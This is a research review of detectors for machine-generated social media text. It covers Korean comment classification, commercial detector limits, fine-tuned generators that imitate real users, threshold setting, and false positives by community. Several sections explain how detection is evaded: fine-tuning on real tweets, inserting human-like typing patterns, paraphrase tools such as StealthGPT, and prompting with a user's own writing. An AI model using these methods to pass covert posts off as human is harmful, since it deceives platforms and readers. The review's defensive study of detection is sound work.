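| Fewer than 6 | 94.1% | 93.5% | 64.6% |

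XDAC differs from ordinary fine-tuning in how it prepares the text. Go and colleagues first used tools that trace a classifier's decisions back to particular characters, and found that people and language models used spacing and repetition differently.

| Feature | Human comments | Machine comments |
|---|---|---|
| Double space | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Line break | 10.2% | 0.001% |
| A character at least twice in a row | 51.7% | 11.6% |
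| A character at least three times in a row | 22.9% | 4.1% |

Standard tokenizers discard much of this information. For example, Korean commenters type ㅋㅋㅋㅋㅋ for laughter, which a standard tokenizer may break into arbitrary pieces. XDAC replaces it with one ㅋ, the number 5 and markers for the start and end of the repetition. It also has tokens for spaces and line breaks, 560 special characters, and 300 phrases typical of people or models, such as a Korean phrase for "it seems" that the models overused. Removing the repetition tokens lowered F1 from 98.5% to 96.3%, while removing the phrase tokens lowered it only to 98.0%.

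Even a short comment can contain strong evidence if it includes one of these clues. A line break was about ten thousand times as common in human comments as in machine ones, so a single one is almost conclusive evidence of a human author. The absence of a clue is much weaker evidence. About 74% of human comments and 99% of machine comments had no unusual spacing or line breaks, so their absence favours a machine by only 1.3 to 1.

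Formatting doesn't explain the result on the shortest comments, where XDAC beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.6 points. How Go and colleagues built the data probably matters more. The machine comments in training and testing came from the same 14 models and the same set of prompts, so a classifier could learn the patterns specific to them. Praise is also a useful clue in this dataset, because 48% of machine comments in the sample that people rated were positive, compared with 10% of human ones. Finally, the dataset includes only human comments with at least four words or 15 characters, which excludes most comments like "Congratulations!".

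Someone who wants to evade XDAC can also imitate the clues. Adding up to 20 repeated characters left its accuracy above 96%, but inserting a wider range of typically human patterns lowered it. When these patterns were inserted at a rate of 20%, the ordinary classifier caught only 7.9% of machine comments. Go and colleagues say that XDAC did better, but they don't give an equally clear figure in the main text. An English version of XDAC, trained on comments from X, YouTube and Instagram, had an F1 of 97.6%, so the approach is not limited to Korean.

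Go and colleagues then ran XDAC on 5.24 million comments posted on the Korean platform Naver between January 2023 and August 2024. It flagged 108,132 of them, or 2.1%. At the 2.6% false positive rate from the test set, XDAC would have flagged about 136,000 comments even if people had written all of them, so the total is not evidence that any were machine-generated.

The researchers singled out the 27,029 flagged comments with the highest scores as likely to be machine-generated. This is more cautious, but they don't report how often human comments score that high. They also found accounts with many flagged comments, which could be better evidence as long as the false positives aren't concentrated among a few people with an unusual style.

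### Minimum lengths in commercial detectors

Go and colleagues also ran GPTZero on the Korean comments, and its F1 was 41.7%. Commercial detectors usually refuse such short texts on their websites, but the study used GPTZero's programming interface (API), which did not enforce a minimum length.

| Detector | Date | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 2026 | 250 characters, about 50 words |
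| Pangram | May 2025 | 50 words |
| Pangram 3.1 | January 2026 | 75 words |
| Pangram 3.2 | 2026 | 50 words |
| Pangram 4 | July 2026 | 50 words |
| Originality.ai | May 2026 | 100 words on the website, none in the API |

GPTZero's figure comes from *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking* (Adam and Cui), an undated page with results from 2026. *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* (Masrour, 2025) explains Pangram's limit with the word "delve", which was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in the company's data. People use the word too, so Pangram's classifier needs the surrounding words to tell whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

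Pangram has both raised and lowered its minimum text length. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) give a minimum of 75 words in *Pangram 3.1*. The company lowered it to 50 with version 3.2 because it had become more confident about posts of 50 to 75 words. At the same false positive rate, version 3.2's miss rate on short social media posts was 17% lower than version 3.1's. Kharisma (2026) writes in *Pangram 4 review* that texts under 50 words remain outside the current version's scope, although Pangram has performed well on some shorter passages. Originality.ai warns on its help page, *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*, that accuracy is lower under 100 words, but it lets API users scan text of any length.

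Above these limits, the best commercial detectors do far better than the model with 0.2 standard deviations per token predicts. Adam and Cui report results on product reviews of at least 250 characters, half of them written by models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPTZero caught 99.0% of the machine reviews and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the human ones, while Pangram 3.2 caught 86.6% and wrongly flagged none. GPTZero ran the comparison, but even Pangram's result would require much more evidence per token than Binoculars gets.

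Fifty words is still far longer than a typical Twitter or Discord post, so a moderator who followed these minimums could check only a small share of the posts on either platform.

A fixed minimum length is also crude, because the length needed varies with the detector and the kind of text. Janga and Zhan suggest measuring the TPR at each length and withholding a verdict wherever it is clearly below a chosen floor. When they required a TPR of 80% at a 5% FPR, none of their three detectors could give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars could, and only at 200 tokens.

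## Models tuned or prompted to imitate real users

A post is also harder to detect when its generator closely imitates ordinary users. Researchers have tested this by including examples of real people's writing in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the generator (training it further) on real posts. Fine-tuning has a much larger effect. In the main experiment on tweets, a leading commercial detector did no better than guessing when the generator had been fine-tuned.

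### Tweets on eleven controversial topics

For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko collected 11,000 English tweets from before March 2022, a thousand on each of eleven topics: abortion, Brexit, climate change, COVID-19, data privacy, feminism, MAGA, #MeToo, refugees and migrants, the war in Ukraine, and the Women's March. They chose topics that influence campaigns are more likely to target than everyday chat.

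GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B then produced 505,159 machine tweets. Some were paraphrases or variations of a human tweet. For others, the model received only a short description of the human tweet's topic and its author's stance. Versions of the four models fine-tuned on either 800 or 2,000 other tweets from 2019, on random subjects, received the same descriptions, so the comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

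Every human tweet about feminism had at least one of five hashtags, because earlier researchers had used those hashtags to find the tweets. The hashtags could have given away which tweets were human, so Dawkins and colleagues kept each pair of human and machine tweets only if the machine tweet met the same search condition. They also removed all mentions and links, which the fine-tuned models imitated badly. Removing them lowered a classifier's accuracy on the most evasive version of GPT-4o from 79.2% to 71.6%.

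The table shows how much GPT-4o's tweets differed in style from human tweets. Each figure is the chance that a random machine tweet has more of a feature than a random human tweet, minus the chance that it has less. For emojis, a value of 1 would mean that every machine tweet had more than every human tweet, and 0 would mean that neither kind tended to have more.

| Feature | GPT-4o, prompted only | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
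|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Mentions | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Capitals relative to lower case | −0.15 | −0.18 |

After fine-tuning, most of the differences between the model's text and human text nearly disappeared. Average length fell from about 210 characters to 150, close to the human average of 140. Hashtags were an exception, as the model went from using too many to using too few. The original gap in contractions was partly a measurement error, because people often type "cant" without the apostrophe and the software didn't count that as a contraction.

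Fine-tuning also brought back swearing, which chat models normally avoid. About 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word, and the rate was very similar in the fine-tuned models' output. The training tweets were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter, so even mild examples were evidently enough to bring swearing back.

### How far detection fell

The next table compares two detectors on a test set of half human tweets and half tweets that the models wrote from descriptions. The first is a RoBERTa classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on other tweets by the same generator. The second is GPTZero, a commercial detector that they used without modification.

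| Generator | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa TPR at 1% FPR | GPTZero accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 99.9% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 13% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted only | 99.7% | 100% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 74.1% | 14% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted only | 99.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 80.3% | 27% | 49.9% |
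| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted only | 99.0% | 99% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 83.8% | 40% | 49.8% |

If a moderator can accept wrongly flagging only one human tweet in a hundred, the classifier misses 87% of fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets (middle column), despite its 71.6% accuracy. This was also the best case for the defender, since the classifier had thousands of labelled examples from the same model it had to detect.

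GPTZero had no such examples, and it failed almost entirely by missing machine text. Its 94.5% accuracy on the prompted tweets means it wrongly flagged at most 11% of the human ones. The second test used nearly the same human tweets, so its 49.4% accuracy there means it caught at most about a tenth of the fine-tuned model's tweets. The prompted tweets were easier to detect because they were about 50% longer than typical human tweets and full of emojis, so GPTZero did well on them even though most tweets are shorter than its current 250-character minimum.

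Giving the model a human tweet to work from also made detection harder, but by much less. The trained classifier was 90.0% accurate on GPT-4o's paraphrases and 86.7% when the model produced ten variations on one tweet. Repeated paraphrasing made the text easier to detect, with accuracy rising to 94.0% after three rounds. MultiSocial's machine posts all come from three rounds of paraphrasing, so detectors may look better on that benchmark than they would on other kinds of imitation.

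People did poorly too. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 30 tweets. One group saw human tweets mixed with tweets from a prompted GPT-4o and was right 61.2% of the time. The other saw the fine-tuned model's tweets instead and was right 53.9% of the time. Participants expected machine tweets to be formal, grammatical, generic and full of emojis and hashtags, which helped the first group but misled the second.

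The participants were not expert readers, and not all were careful. The researchers included two obvious machine tweets, one of which began "As an AI assistant", and discarded the answers of anyone who labelled either as human, which removed well over a third of the participants. People with long experience of chatbots might do better, although the reader in Russell and colleagues' study who relied on slang and contractions would probably have struggled with this task.

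### Training a detector on a close relative

The operator of a covert network has no reason to publish a fine-tuned model, so a platform can't normally collect labelled examples of its output. The platform could instead fine-tune a similar model and train the detector on that model's output. Dawkins and colleagues tested this under much easier conditions than a platform would face. Their substitute had the same base model, fine-tuning method and source of training tweets as the target, and differed only in being trained on 800 tweets instead of 2,000.

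The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each model fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, broken down by which machine tweets RoBERTa was trained on. The figures in the first column differ slightly from those above because they come from separate experiments.

| Target | Target's own tweets | Same model fine-tuned on 800 tweets | Same model, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 69.4% | 50.5% |
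| GPT-4o-mini | 74.5% | 67.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 71.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.4% | 74.9% | 55.9% |

Using a closely related model lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, to 67–75%, which is still well above guessing. Dawkins and colleagues therefore seem to go a little too far in concluding that detection isn't feasible with these methods, even with access to such a model. The results in the last column are worse. A classifier that recognised the prompted version of a model almost perfectly was close to useless against the fine-tuned version, and prompted text is what most training sets contain.

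Transfer in the opposite direction was also limited. A RoBERTa detector trained on tweets from a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets was only 67.9% accurate on tweets from ordinary prompted GPT-4o. A detector that has to handle both kinds of text therefore needs training examples of both.

Fast-DetectGPT worked no better when its measurement model was a different fine-tuned version of the generator than when it was the original model. On text from Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, its AUROC was 0.80 when the same model supplied the probabilities. With the version fine-tuned on 800 tweets, the AUROC fell to 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 it reached with Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning. This may be because each round of fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities differently, so using another fine-tuned version adds noise. On text from the two fine-tuned versions of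 GPT-4o, the AUROC was no higher than 0.56 with any available measurement model.

### An earlier experiment with open models

Tuck and Verma (2024), in *Unmasking the Imposters*, had already fine-tuned open models on far more data, about 91,000 tweets. They used versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o for comparison. Five of the models were "uncensored" variants, which other developers had trained to refuse fewer requests. Each model rewrote human tweets to express the same emotion in different words. Some added hashtags such as #aiwritestweets, which the researchers removed.

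Several detectors were trained for each model, using that model's own output. Text from the uncensored variants was harder to detect, especially text from one based on Mistral and one based on Qwen2. Averaging over five copies of a classifier worked better than using one. Adding stylometric features to a classifier made it slightly worse, perhaps because the network had already learned anything useful in them.

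Tuck and Verma attribute the difference to the removal of moderation. But the uncensored variants were also trained on different instructions from the official versions, and that alone could have changed their style. The measured differences in style were small. Human tweets contained 15.65 different words on average, the uncensored models' tweets 15.62 and the censored models' 15.35. The experiment also can't show how much fine-tuning matters, because it didn't include the open models without fine-tuning.

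### Commercial detectors and imitated blogs

Commercial detectors and generators have both improved since these studies. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human half of the test was 495 passages that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before ChatGPT's release.

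Each model received five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. It then wrote a second piece on the same topic in response to a plain request of a few words. This gave 297 passages of each kind. The models were not fine-tuned.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
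| Style imitations missed, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Style imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Style imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Style imitations missed, science | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors missed almost none of the text written from plain prompts, but they missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations. Scientific writing accounts for much of the increase. On blogs, the genre closest to social media, Pangram and GPTZero still caught about 95% of imitations. Originality.ai did much worse on blogs, mainly because it missed 11 of the 33 passages by GPT-5.5. The blog test included 99 machine-written passages, so the difference between miss rates of 4% and 6% could easily be chance.

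Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. Counting "mixed" as a detection would lower the overall miss rate to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

The passages were about 500 words long, roughly twenty times the length of the tweets in the previous experiments. A detector has many more chances to pick up a lapse in the imitation at that length, so a moderator can infer very little about replies from a 4% miss rate on blog posts. The human authors were also established writers whose archives the models may well have trained on.

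*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate less famous people. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write. The 400 writers had produced emails, news articles, blog posts or Reddit posts. The models came closer to a writer's style in news and email than in blogs and forums, and more examples helped little. GPTZero readily detected most of the output. These texts were also long, averaging over 300 words in every genre.

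### Tests on posts in 2026

Prompted imitation evades detectors better when the text is a short message. Trokhymovych and colleagues had two models imitate Reddit and Telegram users under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained the current discussion and a brief profile of the user's interests and opinions. In the other, it also contained the five most similar discussions the user had joined before. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the output unless the user was known to type them. The table shows AUROC for individual messages.

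| Detector | Profile only | With earlier discussions | Gemma 3n, 8B | Qwen3, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Classifier trained on these imitations | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Giving the generator examples of the user's own writing made every detector less accurate, consistent with Pagan and colleagues' findings. The larger generator's text was also harder to detect, particularly for detectors that hadn't been trained on these imitations. In Chinese, the MultiSocial classifier's AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing.

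The last row suggests that a classifier with the right training data can detect prompted imitation in short messages. But that result depends on training and testing with the same two generators. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.71 on tweets from real bots, whose posts had included messages that revealed a language model. On the same tweets, the MultiSocial classifier reached 0.58 and Binoculars 0.55. Today's covert accounts are probably harder to detect, since these bots date from 2023 or earlier and had already been exposed by their own posts.

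Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*. They gave Qwen3 8B three earlier exchanges by an X user and asked it to write the user's next reply. They gave a second copy of the model the same task after fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples. The posts were about US and German politics. A classifier then sorted the replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned, a task on which guessing would give an F1 of about 0.33.

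| Language | Human replies | Prompted replies | Fine-tuned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Prompted replies stood out most in both languages. They were more cheerful than human replies and used conjunctions differently to join clauses. Fine-tuned replies were closer to human ones on almost every measure, though the classifier could still partly separate them. The dataset has only 1,000 examples per language, and the replies weren't matched for length, which might explain part of the remaining difference.

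In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026), the models imitated a platform's style instead of a person's. Sixteen open models wrote 17,280 texts in ten European languages, with each text written for X, Telegram or Mastodon. Two-thirds of the prompts also named a group of readers, either European conservatives or city dwellers.

Tailoring a text to a platform changed the detection rate more than tailoring it to a group of readers, especially in English. But the English texts averaged 198 words, far too long for an ordinary post on X. The study also included no human texts, so it couldn't measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing.

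### Why results on fine-tuning differ

Dawkins and colleagues saw detection collapse after fine-tuning, while Pagan and colleagues got mixed results, with some base models becoming easier to detect. Dawkins and colleagues used only instruction-tuned chat models, whereas Pagan and colleagues also tested base models, which have less chatbot style for fine-tuning to remove. In Pagan and colleagues' study, too, fine-tuning helped instruction-tuned models most in evading detection.

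Detectors seem to depend heavily on the chatbot style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared several detectors on text from base models and from their chat versions. Pangram and GPTZero were the best at telling chat models' text from human text, and also reacted most strongly to the difference between the base and chat versions. If much of a detector's accuracy comes from recognising the chatbot style, training a generator on real posts removes the signal the detector relies on.

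Larger models also seem to become harder to detect when fine-tuned on the same data. After fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets, detection accuracy fell from at least 99% to 83.8% for the 1B Llama, 80.3% for the 8B Llama and 71.6% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and a different method could account for some of GPT-4o's larger drop.

Tuning a model on 800 tweets lowered the trained classifier's accuracy by 13 to 28 points, depending on the model, but another 1,200 tweets lowered it by only 1 to 4 more. So a study with 91,000 tweets won't necessarily produce less detectable text than one with 2,000, particularly if it uses smaller models.

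The largest differences depend on whether the detector was trained on the generator's output. The table lists the studies that tested the same kind of generator with and without fine-tuning.

| Study | Detector | Trained on the generator's output | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Detection Fails*, GPT-4o | RoBERTa | Yes | 99.9% accuracy | 71.6% accuracy |
| Münker and colleagues, English | Three-way classifier | Yes | F1 0.80 | F1 0.64 |
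| *When Detection Fails*, GPT-4o | GPTZero | No | 94.5% accuracy | 49.4% accuracy |
| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | Pangram | No | 97% flagged | 3% flagged |

The last row comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which had models imitate literary authors. Because it tested literary prose, the shortness of tweets can't be the only reason detectors miss text from fine-tuned models. Detectors trained on the generator's output lose part of their accuracy on such text, and other detectors may lose nearly all of it.

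Detectors can miss text from an unfamiliar model even when it hasn't been fine-tuned. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had models rewrite scientific abstracts. Soon after GPT-5.4's release, Pangram flagged only 34% of that model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, but nearly all of those by older models. Classifiers trained on matching data separated human and machine text almost perfectly, even from a single sentence.

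That seems to conflict with Epoch AI's test, where Pangram detected every plainly prompted passage by the newer GPT-5.5, including the scientific ones. The difference may be due to the prompts, since the models in Epoch AI's test wrote from a few words, while those in the other study rewrote human abstracts. Dawkins and colleagues also found that including human text in the prompt makes the output harder to detect. On social media, a model that replies to a post always has some human text in its prompt.

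## Choosing a threshold and estimating the share of machine-generated posts

A platform that runs a detector on every comment has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. The best threshold depends partly on how common machine-generated comments are, and a test set that is half machine text gives no information about that.

### What a flag is worth

The base rate is the share of machine-generated texts among those a detector checks. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 comments and models wrote 5% of them. Its detector has a TPR of 92.5% and an FPR of about 9%, the rates implied by the Weibo classifier's precision and recall on balanced data. It flags 4,625 of the 5,000 machine comments, but it also flags 8,550 of the 95,000 human ones. Only 35% of the flagged comments are machine-generated, compared with 91% on the balanced test set.

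If π is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to several base rates, with the TPR fixed at 92.5%.

| Machine-generated share | Precision at 9% FPR | Precision at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 72% | 98% |
| 5% | 35% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 65% |

The last column is optimistic, because a threshold high enough to cut the FPR to 0.5% would also miss more machine text. If human and machine scores follow normal curves of equal width, this detector's TPR would drop to about 58%. It would then catch about 2,900 machine comments, miss about 2,100, and wrongly flag 475 human ones, for a precision of 86%.

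### Fixing the tolerated error first

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that anyone using a detector should first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate (FPR) they can accept. For each detector, Jabarian and Imas look for a threshold that keeps the FPR within the cap, then compare how much machine text the detectors miss.

Their corpus has 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 Amazon reviews, 200 blog posts, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, given its topic and length. The detectors were Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 text.

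The table shows what happened when all four used a threshold of 0.5. The ranges cover the four generators.

| Detector | FPR | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few machine texts only because it flagged nearly every text. Using a threshold of 0.5 for every detector is also unfair to some of them, since their scores are on different scales. Jabarian and Imas therefore also chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre, the one that maximized TPR minus FPR. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. With these thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of human texts in any genre and missed at most 2% of machine texts. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%.

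Maximising the difference between TPR and FPR gives a percentage point of each equal weight, but in the stream of 100,000 comments, a point of TPR is 50 machine comments and a point of FPR is 950 people. A policy cap avoids this problem. The next table shows the share of machine texts missed under three caps.

| Cap on FPR | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
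| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero's FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages evidently had the same top score as most of the machine-generated ones. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 14 passages also misses all the machine texts, which explains GPTZero's 100% miss rate. RoBERTa missed more than 99% of machine texts under either of the two stricter caps.

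Jabarian and Imas also tried an FPR cap of 0.01%, but their corpus is too small for it. One false positive among the 1,992 passages gives an FPR of 0.05%, which is what three of the four detectors had under this cap. Even a detector with no false positives on the whole corpus could have a true FPR of up to about 0.15%.

### Results under 50 words

About 8% of the corpus, or 160 human passages, had fewer than 50 words. Originality.ai rejected some of these as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left that detector out. The table gives results for the other two commercial detectors.

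| Genre | GPTZero FPR | Pangram FPR | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1–13% | 0–1% |
| Blog posts | 1.7% | 0% | 0–14% | 0–3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 3.3% | 2.5% | 7–20% | 0–7% |
| News | 0% | 0% | 0–44% | 0–22% |

The percentages for news imply only about nine passages per generator, which is too few for them to be reliable. Pangram's other results are very good for texts below its minimum length. Even so, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.5%, about a third of its flags would be wrong in a stream where 5% of posts are machine-generated.

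The machine texts were probably easy to recognise, and they include some that a person running fake accounts would not post. For example, one short human passage in the paper's appendix is a blogger's crude joke about short people. GPT-4.1's version recommends respectful language, and Claude Sonnet 4's version is a polite refusal to write the joke.

Disguising the text reduced some detectors' accuracy much more than others'. The researchers ran every machine-generated passage through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed 26–77% of passages, depending on genre and generator, while Originality.ai missed 2–21% and Pangram missed at most 5%.

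The study leaves out most of what makes social media difficult. It includes no replies or tweets, and its generators were neither given examples of a user's writing to imitate nor fine-tuned on real posts. Half the human passages come from novels published before 2000, and they strongly affect the results for policy caps, which pool all the genres. The researchers chose thresholds on the same texts they used for testing, but a platform has to choose its threshold before it sees new posts. The human texts came from public datasets, which the detector companies may have trained on.

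### Turning scores into probabilities

Pangram's best thresholds of 0.002 and 1.0 show that a detector's score is not necessarily the probability that a machine wrote the text. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are machine-generated. Two common ways to improve calibration are Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which use labelled texts to fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps.

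The probabilities still depend on the base rate in the labelled texts. If half of those texts were machine-generated, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a machine wrote the text. In a stream where human comments outnumber machine ones by 19 to 1, the same score gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%.

If wrongly suspending a person is 19 times as bad as leaving a machine comment online, a moderator should suspend an account only when the corrected probability is above 95%. In this stream, that requires a calibrated score of about 0.997. Wrongly labeling a comment "possibly AI-generated" does less harm, so a lower threshold might be reasonable for labels.

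Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a particular FPR. In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested Platt scaling, isotonic regression and choosing the threshold with the best F1. All three improved detection somewhat but failed to control false positives. This is unsurprising because none of them takes a target FPR as an input.

### Conformal thresholds

Zhu and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from human texts alone:

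1. Collect *n* texts that people are known to have written, and score them with the detector.
2. Choose the highest acceptable FPR, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, rounding up to a whole number.
4. Flag a new text only if its score is above the threshold.

With 999 human posts and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If a new human post comes from the same source as those 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false positive is at most 1%. This limit holds for any detector, but a poor one will catch little machine-generated text.

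The 1% is an average over many sets of calibration posts. With any one set of 999, the actual FPR would typically differ from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. The method also needs at least 99 human posts for an α of 1%, or 199 for 0.5%. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list, so the only safe choice is to flag nothing.

A single threshold can work very differently for long and short posts. In the data that Zhu and colleagues used, longer texts tended to look more machine-like, so long human texts raised the threshold and short machine texts fell below it. Janga and Zhan found the opposite for Binoculars, which wrongly flagged far more 10-token texts than 200-token ones. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths solves the problem in both cases.

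The next table shows the effect on TPR at an FPR limit of 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 human texts from each benchmark and tested on 2,500 human and 2,500 machine texts. Their own benchmark, RealDet, is in English and Chinese and includes reviews and Reddit discussions.

| Detector and benchmark | One threshold | Thresholds by length |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, RealDet | 73.6% | 84.3% |
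| Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | 51.7% | 69.3% |
| Binoculars, MAGE | 24.1% | 73.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, MAGE | 48.6% | 51.4% or 61.2% |

The last cell has two figures because the paper's tables give different values. Separate thresholds helped in every row, though the size of the gain varies a lot, and false positives stayed within the chosen limits in the main tests. But no threshold can make up for the lack of evidence in a short comment.

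The guarantee also fails if the calibration posts differ from the posts being checked. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on a single genre (BBC news, scientific abstracts or Reddit explanations), its FPR on other data was relatively high. Calibrating on a mixture of genres worked better. The obvious choice for a platform is to calibrate on its own posts, in the same language and format as the ones it will check.

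Recent posts that people certainly wrote are hard to find, since only posts from before ChatGPT are safe to label as human. A platform could calibrate on recent posts without knowing who wrote them. Any machine posts among them would tend to raise the threshold, so the detector would wrongly flag fewer human posts but miss more machine posts. If 5% of the calibration posts were machine-generated and α were 1%, even a perfect detector's threshold would fall among the scores of the machine posts, and it would miss most machine posts.

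### Who gets wrongly flagged

A detector with an overall FPR of 1% can have a much higher FPR for some groups of people. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of posts by most users but 10% of posts from a community that writes 5% of all posts, its overall FPR is just under 1%.

In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran open detectors on English Reddit and YouTube comments of more than 50 tokens. The comments were from 2019, when people wrote practically everything on these sites, so nearly every flag is an error. The table shows the share of comments flagged in three Reddit forums, with margins of error of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

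| Detector | r/Democrat | r/Republicans | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |

A threshold that gives a low false positive rate on one dataset can give a much higher rate on another. RAIDAR asks a language model to rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes, while Ghostbuster feeds token probabilities from weaker models into a classifier. The researchers trained both to have a false positive rate of 1% on their original test data, but the two wrongly flagged between 9% and 21% of comments across Reddit and YouTube.

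Dutta and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion. Ghostbuster flagged r/Republicans more often than r/Democrat, and the difference for Binoculars is well within the margin of error. On YouTube, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged fewer comments on CNN's videos than on Fox News's.

The results for r/BlackPeopleTwitter also depend on the detector. Binoculars and RADAR flagged this forum the most, and the other two detectors flagged it the least. If one detector is fair to a community, a platform can't assume that another will be.

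Every detector for which there was a comparison wrongly flagged comments about LGBTQ+ people more often than comments in general. On the three news channels, Ghostbuster wrongly flagged 27–30% of comments about LGBTQ+ people and 17–21% of comments in general. For RAIDAR, the figures were 19–21% and 14–17%. These comments were not necessarily written by LGBTQ+ people, so their topic or length might explain the gap.

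The researchers repeatedly found human comments that RAIDAR had confidently flagged as machine-generated and added them to its training data, much as Pangram does with hard-negative mining. Retraining this way lowered RAIDAR's FPR from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News comments, but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments. The audit didn't include GPTZero or Pangram, so it doesn't directly measure how often they make such errors.

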